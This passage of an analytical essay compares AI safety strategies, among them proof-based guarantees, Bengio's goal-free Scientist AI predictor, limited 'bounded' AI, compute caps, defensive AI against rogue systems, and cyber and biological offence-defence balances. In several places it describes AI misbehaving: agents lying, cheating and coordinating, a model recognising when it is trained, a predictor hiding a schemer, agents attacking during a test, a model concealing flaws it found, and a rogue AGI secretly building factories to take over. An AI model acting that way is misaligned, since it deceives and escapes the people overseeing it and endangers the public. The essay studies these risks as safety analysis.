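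Dalrymple's own version, the Open Agency Architecture, is especially ambitious. Many AI systems just short of general intelligence would help to write a detailed simulation of the world. Another AI would propose courses of action, and people would allow only those that passed the required tests in the simulation. The proposing AI could be strong enough to do important work, because people would rely on the proof for safety rather than on the AI being weak.

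A theorem prover could help here by proving that a plan satisfies the specification, since the proofs would probably be far too long for people to write by hand. But the approach needs much more than Yudkowsky's oracle, because an AI that can only prove theorems cannot determine what belongs in the simulation.

That is the weakest part of the plan, because the proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million if the model is right, and that people think there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something decisive. The proof then guarantees only that the total risk is no more than

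0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 ≈ 2%.

To guarantee a risk below one in 10,000, anyone relying on a proof of safety would have to be more than 99.99% sure that its model of the world left out nothing decisive. Better theorem proving only reduces the already tiny chance of an error in the proof. To reduce the chance that the model omits something decisive, people have to learn more about biology, computers and human behaviour, and about how an AI might surprise them.

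An AI that models the world well enough to predict catastrophes also contains a good deal of information about how to cause them. The systems that write the simulation might also deliberately leave a flaw in it. To guard against this, Dalrymple proposes that they write it in a language designed by humans, so that formal methods could check it automatically. Such checks can find contradictions and broken rules, but they are unlikely to reveal that a model omits a disease nobody has thought of.

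A proof about one developer's AI also doesn't stop others from building an unproven one. Supporters can reply that a strong AI with a trustworthy proof could take on a protective task that no weak AI can do. If so, one developer might be enough. But that developer would first have to build the simulation, while its rivals could skip that work and get ahead.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

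Yudkowsky's oracle might be hostile, so he gives it almost no way to act. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to train an AI that has no goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traces the incidents of 2026 to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then train the models by trial and error, rewarding them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters, and afterwards the models behave as if the rewards were still coming. He expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced ones.

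In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build it, divides agency into intelligence, goals, and the means of acting on the world. It aims to give the system as much intelligence as possible and as little as possible of the other two.

The most detailed safety argument so far comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system works in three steps:

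1. Before training, a program labels the data to separate facts from claims. If a website calls a drug harmless, the data records that the website made this claim. Whether the drug really is harmless remains an open question, and the predictor has to estimate the answer.
2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are, given all the evidence. It can answer at once, or a second component can suggest possible explanations for the predictor to weigh.
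3. When someone asks a question, separate software decides whether to release the answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the harm that the answer might cause, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

The labels are meant to keep the predictor from copying people's aims. If the drug's maker has a reason to lie, an ordinary language model may learn to write similar advertisements. The Scientist AI would treat the maker's wish to sell the drug as one explanation for the claim, and the drug's safety as another.

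The other main safeguard is that training never depends on what the predictor's answers cause. Suppose it forecasts a run on a bank, and the forecast frightens customers into withdrawing their money. If its developers rewarded it when the forecast came true, they might teach it to make self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it on a fixed set of data, and do not choose between versions according to what happened after people used them. They call this "consequence invariance". The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

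The check on harm compares releasing an answer with withholding it. If the predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of harm without the answer and 1% with it, releasing the answer raises the odds of harm about tenfold. A rule that allowed at most a threefold increase would block it. Because the predictor that produces the answer also estimates the harm, a dangerous predictor would have to misjudge harm repeatedly and in mutually consistent ways.

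Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the best estimates the data supports. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by within a group. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most R times C. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would be 100%, and so useless.

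They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. Suppose harm required a predictor to underestimate the danger on twenty separate questions, and it had a 10% chance of doing so on each. If the errors were independent, the chance of all twenty would be 10⁻²⁰. If one hidden cause produced all twenty, the chance could be as high as 10%. The size of R therefore depends largely on whether anything inside the predictor could link the errors.

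The number C is harder to judge. Training routinely finds networks that would almost never occur by chance, such as ones that can write a sentence. Bengio and colleagues need training to favour accurate predictors without favouring dangerous ones over safe ones that are equally accurate. They argue that it will, because nothing in training rewards the effects that would make a predictor dangerous. But a network that is good at predicting scheming people might contain something that schemes, even if scheming was never rewarded. They acknowledge this, but argue that such a schemer would have to either be visible in the system's explanations or keep up a pattern of errors that training penalises. They also concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words.

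The proof doesn't cover misuse by people, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or several predictors influencing one another. It measures harm by the best estimate the data supports, so a hazard could pass the check if the data contains no sign of it. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling program must do but don't supply a finished one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

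A separate LawZero study gives some support to Bengio's worry about ordinary models. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of open language models, then used multiple-choice questions to ask them which sentence had been affected. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. LawZero raises the possibility that a model could use such signs to recognise when it is being trained. The study doesn't show that any model does this unprompted. If one did, its good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

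A Scientist AI would still have dangerous knowledge. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, and carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from making the predictor part of an agent. They reply that the surrounding software would be open to inspection and would block harmful steps. That helps if the owner is careful, but a thief or a careless owner could remove the software.

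LawZero's answer to the objection that others will still build dangerous agents is to use the Scientist AI to watch other companies' agents and block harmful actions, and also to speed up research, including research on AI safety. It would have to persuade those companies to install the monitor. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks the monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, so donors, governments or AI companies would have to pay to train it on the same scale as the leading models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million, far less than the tens of billions of dollars the industry spends on research each year.

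Bengio doesn't claim that a technical solution would be enough. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he separates the problem of controlling an AI from the problem of getting companies and countries to act safely. Even if researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, somebody might build one without the safeguards or use a controlled one to seize power. In November 2026, CBS News reported that Bengio wants companies, governments and AI workers to stop developing ever more capable systems (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

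### High in some abilities and low in others

Mateusz proposes limiting the abilities themselves. A Bounded AI would be very good at what its users need and poor at the things that, combined with those skills, would make it dangerous. He calls the range where an AI is strong enough to be valuable but weak enough to be safe the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". It differs from the sweet spot Rogero and Greenblatt argued about because Mateusz does not put an AI's strength on a single scale. For example, an AI could be superhuman at finding drugs and still hopeless at persuading people.

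For each use, the developers would write down how large the AI's effects could become, inside and outside its area of work, and how easily people could interrupt them. The larger or less certain the effects, the better people would have to be able to interrupt them. An AI laboratory assistant, for example, would need to read the scientific literature, plan searches for new drugs and design experiments. The developers would not let it have a good understanding of human psychology or the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere. A person, or an automatic system that isn't an AI, would check each experiment before it began.

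Mateusz discusses a scheme to train a scientist AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate its output into English, but only if it concerned medical research. If the scientist AI escaped, it would struggle to manipulate anyone, and modern Sumerian on the internet would be easy to notice. Mateusz doesn't necessarily take this seriously as a plan, but it illustrates how gaps in an AI's knowledge, as well as software, could act as barriers. He also considers his idea related to Drexler's AI services, which deliver limited results with limited resources in a limited time.

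Yudkowsky doubts that developers could set an AGI's abilities at different levels, because abilities carry over from one task to another and an AGI has no separately built module for each subject. One of Mateusz's examples, an AI that writes software but cannot deliberately introduce security flaws, illustrates the problem. A programmer who knows how to find such a flaw will usually know how to introduce one.

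Mateusz replies that developers can limit the whole system as well as the model. They could forbid a programming AI from improving itself and require formal proofs or extensive tests of its work. They could also leave unnecessary subjects out of its training, since an AI that researches drugs needn't know about politics. He points to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and has greatly helped biologists but cannot cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

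AlphaFold is good evidence that very useful narrow systems can exist, but weaker evidence that they can replace general ones. When Mateusz wrote in early 2025, he could cite a model that answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly, though he admitted that nobody knew how long such gaps would last. OpenAI's mathematical results point the other way, because the company obtained an expert skill by building a more capable general model. Developers might be able to produce the same skill in a narrower AI, but they would need a reason to do so.

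Mateusz also excludes some of the work people most want AI to help with. Developers can limit an AI safely only if they understand its field well enough to predict its effects, and he thinks they don't understand alignment research that well. Bounded AI could do the parts of it that people can check, but not take over the whole. So his main hope is that companies might lose interest in racing to build AGI if limited systems proved safe and almost as profitable.

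A reader objected that persuading a few companies would not be enough, because many others would soon be able to build a powerful unaligned AI and one of them would. The reader thought that a bounded AI should aim at a pivotal act instead. The reply was that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kinds of AI are already in use, so good limited systems might change it. That is possible, but it would not stop a developer who wants an unlimited AI for the power it would bring.

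### Tools in place of agents

An AI can also leave every action to a person. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a critic of MIRI's approach, contrasted tools with agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool explains the result to its user instead of carrying the action out. A route planner is a tool. Karnofsky thought a general tool might help so much with making AI safe that work on the problem before the tool existed would be unnecessary.

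In Mateusz's summary of the objections, agents are often more useful, so users will want to let the tool act. They may follow the wording of a rule against agents while defeating its purpose. And a capable enough AI that wants to achieve its users' goals would have reasons to become more like an agent. Karnofsky had already answered this last point by saying that a tool wants nothing and only reports a calculation. His answer works for a program whose steps people wrote, but it is less reassuring for a neural network, because its developers may not know what it has learned to calculate.

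The physicist Anthony Aguirre is concerned more with how powerful and general AI becomes than with the line between advice and action. In *Close the Gates* (2024), he argues that people can have nearly all the benefits they want without general AI that surpasses human experts. He would firmly limit both the total computing used to train a single neural network and how fast it runs, and would probably add other limits. He points out that humanity has refrained from developing other technologies, such as human cloning. Any benefit that needed stronger AI could wait until people decided together to pursue it.

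His reference point for training is about 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. He notes that this is close to a rough figure for the human brain, which may perform up to 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, and

10¹⁶ × 10⁹ = 10²⁵.

The match may be a coincidence, since estimates for the brain vary widely. Such a limit is attractive because officials could measure computing power much more easily than intelligence.

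Better algorithms would weaken a limit on training computing every year. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model trained under the same limit ten years later would be as good as one trained with about 1,000 times as much computing at the start. A limit on the speed of each network would not restrict how many copies people ran at once. Aguirre's proposal would therefore depend heavily on his "further limits", which somebody would have to keep tightening. He also wrote when AI could not yet outdo the best human experts in their own fields. By October 2026, OpenAI was claiming solutions to problems that experts had left open for decades, so a limit at his original level might require companies to give up systems they already have.

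Useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate here too, because a tool that gives excellent advice can gain influence without taking any action. Aguirre's later argument in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive whose AI is so reliable that the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". His remedy is to keep the tools weak enough for people to understand the advice. But Bengio thinks even a narrow AI that was good only at AI research would be dangerous. One trained model could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and rapidly develop stronger systems.

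Aguirre accepts that others will build unlimited systems if they are free to, so he wants limits that apply to everyone. He describes four ways a race can end: by agreement or outside force, by one side winning and stopping the rest, by the racers destroying one another's ability to continue, or by several of them reaching superintelligence. He thinks a side that seemed about to win would invite attack from nuclear-armed rivals. If he is right, only the first ending is safe, and it depends on governments agreeing to limits and enforcing them.

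### How many developers have to take part

The proposals differ a great deal in what they could achieve if only one developer adopted them.

| Proposal | If one developer adopts it | If nearly all developers adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem-proving oracle | It gains trustworthy mathematical knowledge, and its rivals carry on | The danger falls for as long as nobody builds another kind of AI |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | It might safely use a strong AI to protect others, if its world model is right | Every strong AI comes with a proof of the same kind |
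| Scientist AI | It can speed up safety research and monitor its own agents | Honest monitors watch most of the world's agents |
| Bounded AI | It removes its own share of the danger | Only the developers who refuse still pose the original danger |
| Aguirre's limits | It falls behind, and its rivals carry on | The race stops for as long as people enforce and update the limits |

Bounded AI and Aguirre's limits work only if almost every developer adopts them. In the earlier example, six developers each carry a 10% risk, for a joint risk of 47%. If three of them switch to harmless limited systems, the joint risk falls only to 27%, and even a single developer who refuses leaves a risk of 10%. These proposals require less trust in AI than the others do, but they are much harder to achieve politically.

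With Guaranteed Safe AI, one developer could in principle do much more, because its system might be strong enough to protect everybody. But errors in the proof or the world model would also matter far more. One that would be a nuisance in a drug-discovery tool could be fatal in an AI powerful enough to restrain other developers.

Scientist AI falls between them, because others could benefit from it without giving up their own systems. Suppose one of the six developers published a monitor that halved the risk of any agents it watched, and four of the six installed it. The joint risk would fall from 47% to

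1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.9² ≈ 34%.

That is a larger reduction than one developer could achieve by making only its own AI perfectly safe. But the two developers that refused the monitor would still carry a joint risk of 19%.

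## Whether AI can defend against other AI

If some developers refuse every monitor and limit, safe AI will have to protect people from whatever those developers build. Many people hope it can. Well-behaved AI systems would probably outnumber a rogue one, and their owners would have far more money, chips and public trust. These systems could repair the world's software, watch for intruders and help people respond to an attack. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects good AI to stop bad AI in this way. Christiano's free-energy argument is about keeping a rogue AI from gaining enough resources to be dangerous, whereas here the defenders have to win even when it attacks.

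Well-behaved AI's chances of stopping a rogue AI depend on the offence-defence balance, which is what an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance favours the defender by 3 to 1. Well-behaved AI with nine times a rogue's resources could hold out unless defending costs more than nine times as much as attacking. The balance can differ greatly between types of attack, such as breaking into a bank's computers and releasing a disease.

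### Why outnumbering the attacker may not be enough

A defender has to protect every weak point because an attacker can choose any one of them. The usual remedy is to stack several imperfect defences so that each covers holes in the others. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) recommends this "Swiss cheese" approach. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But an AI can make a thousand attempts, which gives it about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

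Layers of defence also help only if the attacker has to get through all of them. Even well-secured computers would not stop an AI that could take over by making a sufficiently deadly disease. otto.barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. That follows from the definitions, so it doesn't show that any such field exists.

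Safe AI would also have to obey the law and its owners. A private security firm's AI could protect its clients' computers but would have few powers elsewhere. A police AI would have to stay within its own country and wait until a rogue AI broke a law. An army's AI could act abroad, but might start a war by doing so. Meanwhile, the rogue AI could break into servers, steal money, and get people to work for it by paying or deceiving them. Its owner might also refuse to let others stop it, because they didn't believe it was dangerous or because they wanted it to take over.

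Lawful defenders also have some advantages, including legal budgets, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could give them wider powers in advance, but otto.barten and Martin warn that such powers could threaten citizens, and that legislators might not grant them unless the public understood the danger from AI.

Some attacks may have no good defence. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, imagines in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that developers learn to make AGI follow orders, and that more and more people control one. Eventually somebody tells theirs to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and keep improving its own intelligence and weapons until it can win. Better network security would not prevent this, because the AI would not have to attack a network until it was ready. Herd thinks the first to strike would probably win, since it is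 easier to set off explosions by surprise than to stop them. He also expects the least scrupulous owner to strike first.

One reader objected that if striking first reliably wins, a careful developer could do it as a pivotal act, and if it doesn't, there is less to fear. Herd answered that a pivotal act might succeed and still be bloody, so decent people would put it off. He thinks a handful of governments with powerful AI might coexist for a time, as nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely. His scenario assumes that nobody finds the hidden factories, and he accepts that a coalition with its own AGIs might prevent it by watching everyone, though perhaps with a terrible loss of privacy.

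### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

AI will let both attackers and defenders do much more than they can now, so it matters which side benefits when both increase their efforts equally. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the extra effort often helps attackers at first and defenders later. The paper compares this to building a wall along a border. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half the border, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value.

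Their main example from computing is the "zero-day", a flaw in software that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D, each at random. The expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) ÷ N.

In a program with ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. If each side finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero, because the defenders know about every flaw the attacker knows about.

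Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and will win at any point they cover fully. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, about two missiles in ten get past, or twenty in a hundred. The ship can't launch enough interceptors to block every missile, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with diseases for later work.

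Software therefore looks like a promising field for defensive AI. It would be even more promising if AI tools tended to find the same flaws whoever used them, because the attacker would then find fewer flaws that the defenders had missed. But the model assumes that nobody writes new flaws into the program, and that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defenders find it, when in practice somebody also has to fix it. If each side finds eight of the ten flaws but the defenders fix only two, the attacker can use 6.4 of them on average instead of 1.6.

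### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will usually favour defenders. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They argue that safeguards inside an AI model will always let some misuse through, because the model often has no information about what its work is for. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They therefore argue that the main protection should be where attacks arrive, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. They would defend against biological attacks by screening purchases of dangerous materials, and they expect the same kinds of protection to work against misaligned AI.

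Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which means limiting the harm when something goes wrong. They consider the alternative, keeping powerful AI in few hands (nonproliferation), impractical because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the costs keep falling. Nonproliferation would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, malicious programs could spread around the world because so many computers ran Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model might be just as widely shared. Early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and help for defenders who want to adopt AI would be useful whoever is right about superintelligence. But they concede that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging openly released models, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

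That concession is important because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise of Yudkowsky's argument. They don't expect AI to become superintelligent suddenly, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect AI's effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change. Factories needed nearly forty years to get much benefit from electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. They also argue that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, so its faults would show up early.

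However, slow adoption also makes defence harder. A hospital has to test a security update and find a time to install it, whereas a criminal or a rogue AI can use a new tool on the day it appears. Trying AI out in minor jobs also offers no protection against a system that attacks before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did during a test in July 2026. Resilience depends on defenders moving faster than organisations usually do, and the most evidence on whether AI can make that happen comes from cyber security.

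### Finding flaws in software and fixing them

AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI must carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the earlier GPT-5.5.

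So many steps also give defenders many chances to notice the attack, and the attacker has to succeed at every step. If each step carried a 5% chance of detection, only about 19% of 32-step attacks would go unnoticed. But at 1% a step, about 72% would, and even an alert defender may be too slow to interrupt an AI that works in minutes.

AI has also become much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave its models 250 attempts, using 50 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web programs. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts and the older Claude Opus 4.6 in two. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the test, which was easier than a real attack because the models started from known crashes and Anthropic had removed Firefox's other defences.

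Because of these abilities, Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic, the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.

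OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak for defenders it has approved. It expanded the programme in August, arguing in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. The most specialised level of access lets defenders test systems with authorised attacks. OpenAI's own researchers used Daybreak to find two linked flaws in the Chrome browser. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had patched both, but OpenAI listed only the first as fixed.

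Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, more than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

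Repairs are much harder to count. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches by October, about 7% of the flaws found. The partners' data came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times as high.

Progress in open-source software has been far slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintained the affected programs, and they had patched 75. Each serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by 2 November the company's count of possible flaws had reached 37,966. Anthropic had publicly listed 5,276 of these as real and distinct, and 217 of those, or about 4%, were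 marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that since September the count of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. VulnCheck sells security services, so it isn't a disinterested critic. Anthropic has said that it probably misses some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them, but it would have to be missing thousands for most of the listed flaws to have been fixed.

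Many of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described only minor ones. Outside firms confirmed about 91% of the first 1,900 findings they checked, but Help Net Security notes that these were probably the most promising ones. Only one of eight flaws that Mythos rated critical kept that rating after independent review. The model could read the code but often couldn't determine how people had set up the software or what access an attacker would already need. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust figures without the details.

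Organisations fix flaws faster when they own the code. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on one of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI says human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed in the first months of its scanning service. OpenAI is also trying to help volunteers through Patch the Planet. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects have joined, including curl and the programming language Python.

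These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, since defenders with early access have found many flaws before most attackers could. But AI has made flaws easier for everyone to find, and defenders still have to fix them. Much of that work is checking reports, agreeing on changes and installing updates, which will be hardest for organisations with small security teams. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that customers of large technology firms benefit from those firms' spending on security, but often run software of their own that nobody else will protect.

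### How much time a head start gives

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have similar models. The time between the first developer reaching a capability and others reaching it is called the diffusion lag. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The research group Epoch AI estimates a shorter general lag of about four months, and AISI estimates four to seven months for cyber skills.

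How much defenders can do in that time depends on how fast people install patches. If the share of unpatched systems halves every h months, the share still exposed after a lead of L months is

(1/2)^(L ÷ h).

These are the results for three possible leads and two invented patching rates:

| Defenders' lead | Unpatched share halves every two months | Unpatched share halves every month |
|---|---|---|
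| 4 months | 25% | 6% |
| 7 months | 9% | 0.8% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Patching twice as fast helps defenders as much as doubling the lead, and they may have more control over how fast they patch. Anthropic wants developers to release fixes sooner and to press users harder to install them.

The table understates how many systems would stay exposed, because its figures are calculated as if every patch existed on the first day. If people spend the first two months of a four-month lead confirming flaws and writing patches, 50% of systems stay exposed at the slower rate and 25% at the faster one. Some old devices will never receive a patch. Leaving 6% exposed might be good enough against a malicious program that needs millions of computers to spread, but not against an attacker who wants one particular laboratory or power station that is in that 6%.

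Such a lead also protects people only from developers who are behind. If the dangerous AI is the leading company's own newest model, defenders outside the company will have only weaker systems to use against it. This is a realistic possibility, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from one of the leading developers. A company could reduce the danger by using each new model to find flaws in its own systems, and in important software elsewhere, before giving the model more freedom. It would have to supervise the model closely during this work, because the model might conceal some of what it found.

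### Disease

Biology is probably harder to defend than cyber security, because people can't update their bodies as they update software. otto.barten and Martin judge that biology strongly favours attackers at present, while cyber security favours them only moderately. They call these judgements speculative, and wrote parts of their analysis with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found biological attack easier than defence, and says AI may widen the gap. It warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up attackers, because the same knowledge often serves both.

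It isn't clear how much AI has helped unskilled attackers so far. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Few people in either group completed the whole series, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but that could have been chance. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

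AI could help to prevent an attack by screening orders for artificial DNA. It might recognise a dangerous design that isn't on any list of known ones. A firm that screened its orders well might refuse the order in Yudkowsky's takeover story. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so screening works best when the law requires it of every supplier.

Once a disease is spreading, AI could help doctors notice it sooner and researchers design a vaccine faster. Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease when doctors discover it, and the number doubles every week. If a vaccine takes 20 weeks and nothing else slows the spread, about 105 million people will have caught the disease by then. Saving four weeks on the vaccine would reduce this to about 6.6 million, and so would discovering the outbreak four weeks earlier. But an attacker could cancel either benefit by infecting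 16 times as many people at the start. AI also can't shorten every stage, because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

Better AI doesn't guarantee a cure either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein model may not easily find an antidote to a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed. In that case, a diffusion lag would give defenders little protection, however well they used it. It would be safer to rely on measures that work even if no one has identified the disease, such as clean indoor air and protective equipment. Enough of these would bring people close to the complete coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires. Governments would have to pay for them before an attack, and most of the work would be making and installing equipment, which AI can do less to speed up.

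### From human attackers to superhuman ones

Almost all the evidence about attack and defence comes from conflicts between humans. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the balance between the two rarely changes, partly because a graph of deaths in war shows no clear long-term trend. The reply *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, give attackers an enormous advantage, but they have killed few people in war since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation.

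A misaligned AI might not share that fear. Human criminals usually want money and to stay out of prison, and even hostile governments want to live in the world afterwards. Defences that depend on an attacker's motives may therefore fail against an AI, and defences that depend on an attacker's lack of skill may fail too. The trial with novices tested whether AI could teach people what to do in a laboratory, but a superhuman AI would already know, and would need only people or robots to do the physical work. This is one reason to expect controls on materials and equipment to work better than controls on information.

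Software repairs would also keep some of their value, since no attacker can use a flaw that no longer exists. But defenders can repair only the flaws they find. If today's AI finds ten flaws in a program and people fix them all, the program looks secure, but a much more intelligent AI might find fifteen others to exploit. A mathematical proof that a program contains no flaws of a certain kind would hold against an attacker of any intelligence, as long as the proof described the program and the machine correctly. It would not protect the program's users from deception.

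In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's analysis, Herd wrote that the defences they describe would work against AGI but not really against an AI that could plan and invent at a superhuman level. He expects them to provide "months to years of improved safety", which might still be crucial in getting through the most dangerous period. otto.barten replied that people disagree about how powerful AI will become and how it might attack, so for now they should prepare both for a world where defence wins and for one where it doesn't.

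## Whether institutions would use the help to slow or stop dangerous development

If defence against a superhuman AI works only temporarily, somebody still has to keep developers from building one. Governments can pass laws and inspect data centres, and companies can agree to slow down together. A safe AI could help them even if it couldn't stop anyone itself. How much it could help depends on what is holding these institutions back. Some may not know how great the danger is or be able to check whether a rival is keeping its promises, and AI might supply that knowledge. Others may understand the danger and still want to build a superhuman AI before their rivals do.

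### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act is pivotal and calls the claim important. But unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that if one company or government can make the world safe only by gaining a frightening amount of power, none of them should try to do it alone.

In an earlier essay, also from 2022, Critch argued against a view he had heard from dozens of people, that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware because one careful developer doesn't stop the others. He accepted that somebody else would probably build an unsafe AGI, but said the conclusion didn't follow, because the group doesn't have to stop the others itself. Before it has an AGI, it will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders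 who had not believed them possible. Those people can then help to bring in rules.

He also thinks such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate it. They will distrust outsiders and, as the company grows, one another. Its chief executive may worry that one of them will leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Rivals will hear of the plan from former employees and hurry to build AGI first. Once the company has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

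Whether this harm outweighs the benefit depends on the act's chance of success. Take again six developers who each carry a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a joint risk of 47%. Suppose that one of them plans to stop the other five by force, and that fear of the plan makes those five work more hastily, raising their individual risks to 15%. If the act succeeds, only the first developer's 10% remains. If it fails, the joint risk is

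1 − 0.9 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 60%.

With these invented numbers, the plan reduces the overall risk only if it has more than about a 26% chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky could answer that companies already racing as fast as they can won't go much faster out of fear. In that case the plan would add little risk, and even a small chance of success would justify it.

### The AI immune system

Critch still wants a change as large as a pivotal act would bring. He calls that change a pivotal outcome. When many institutions each bring about part of it, he calls their combined work a pivotal process.

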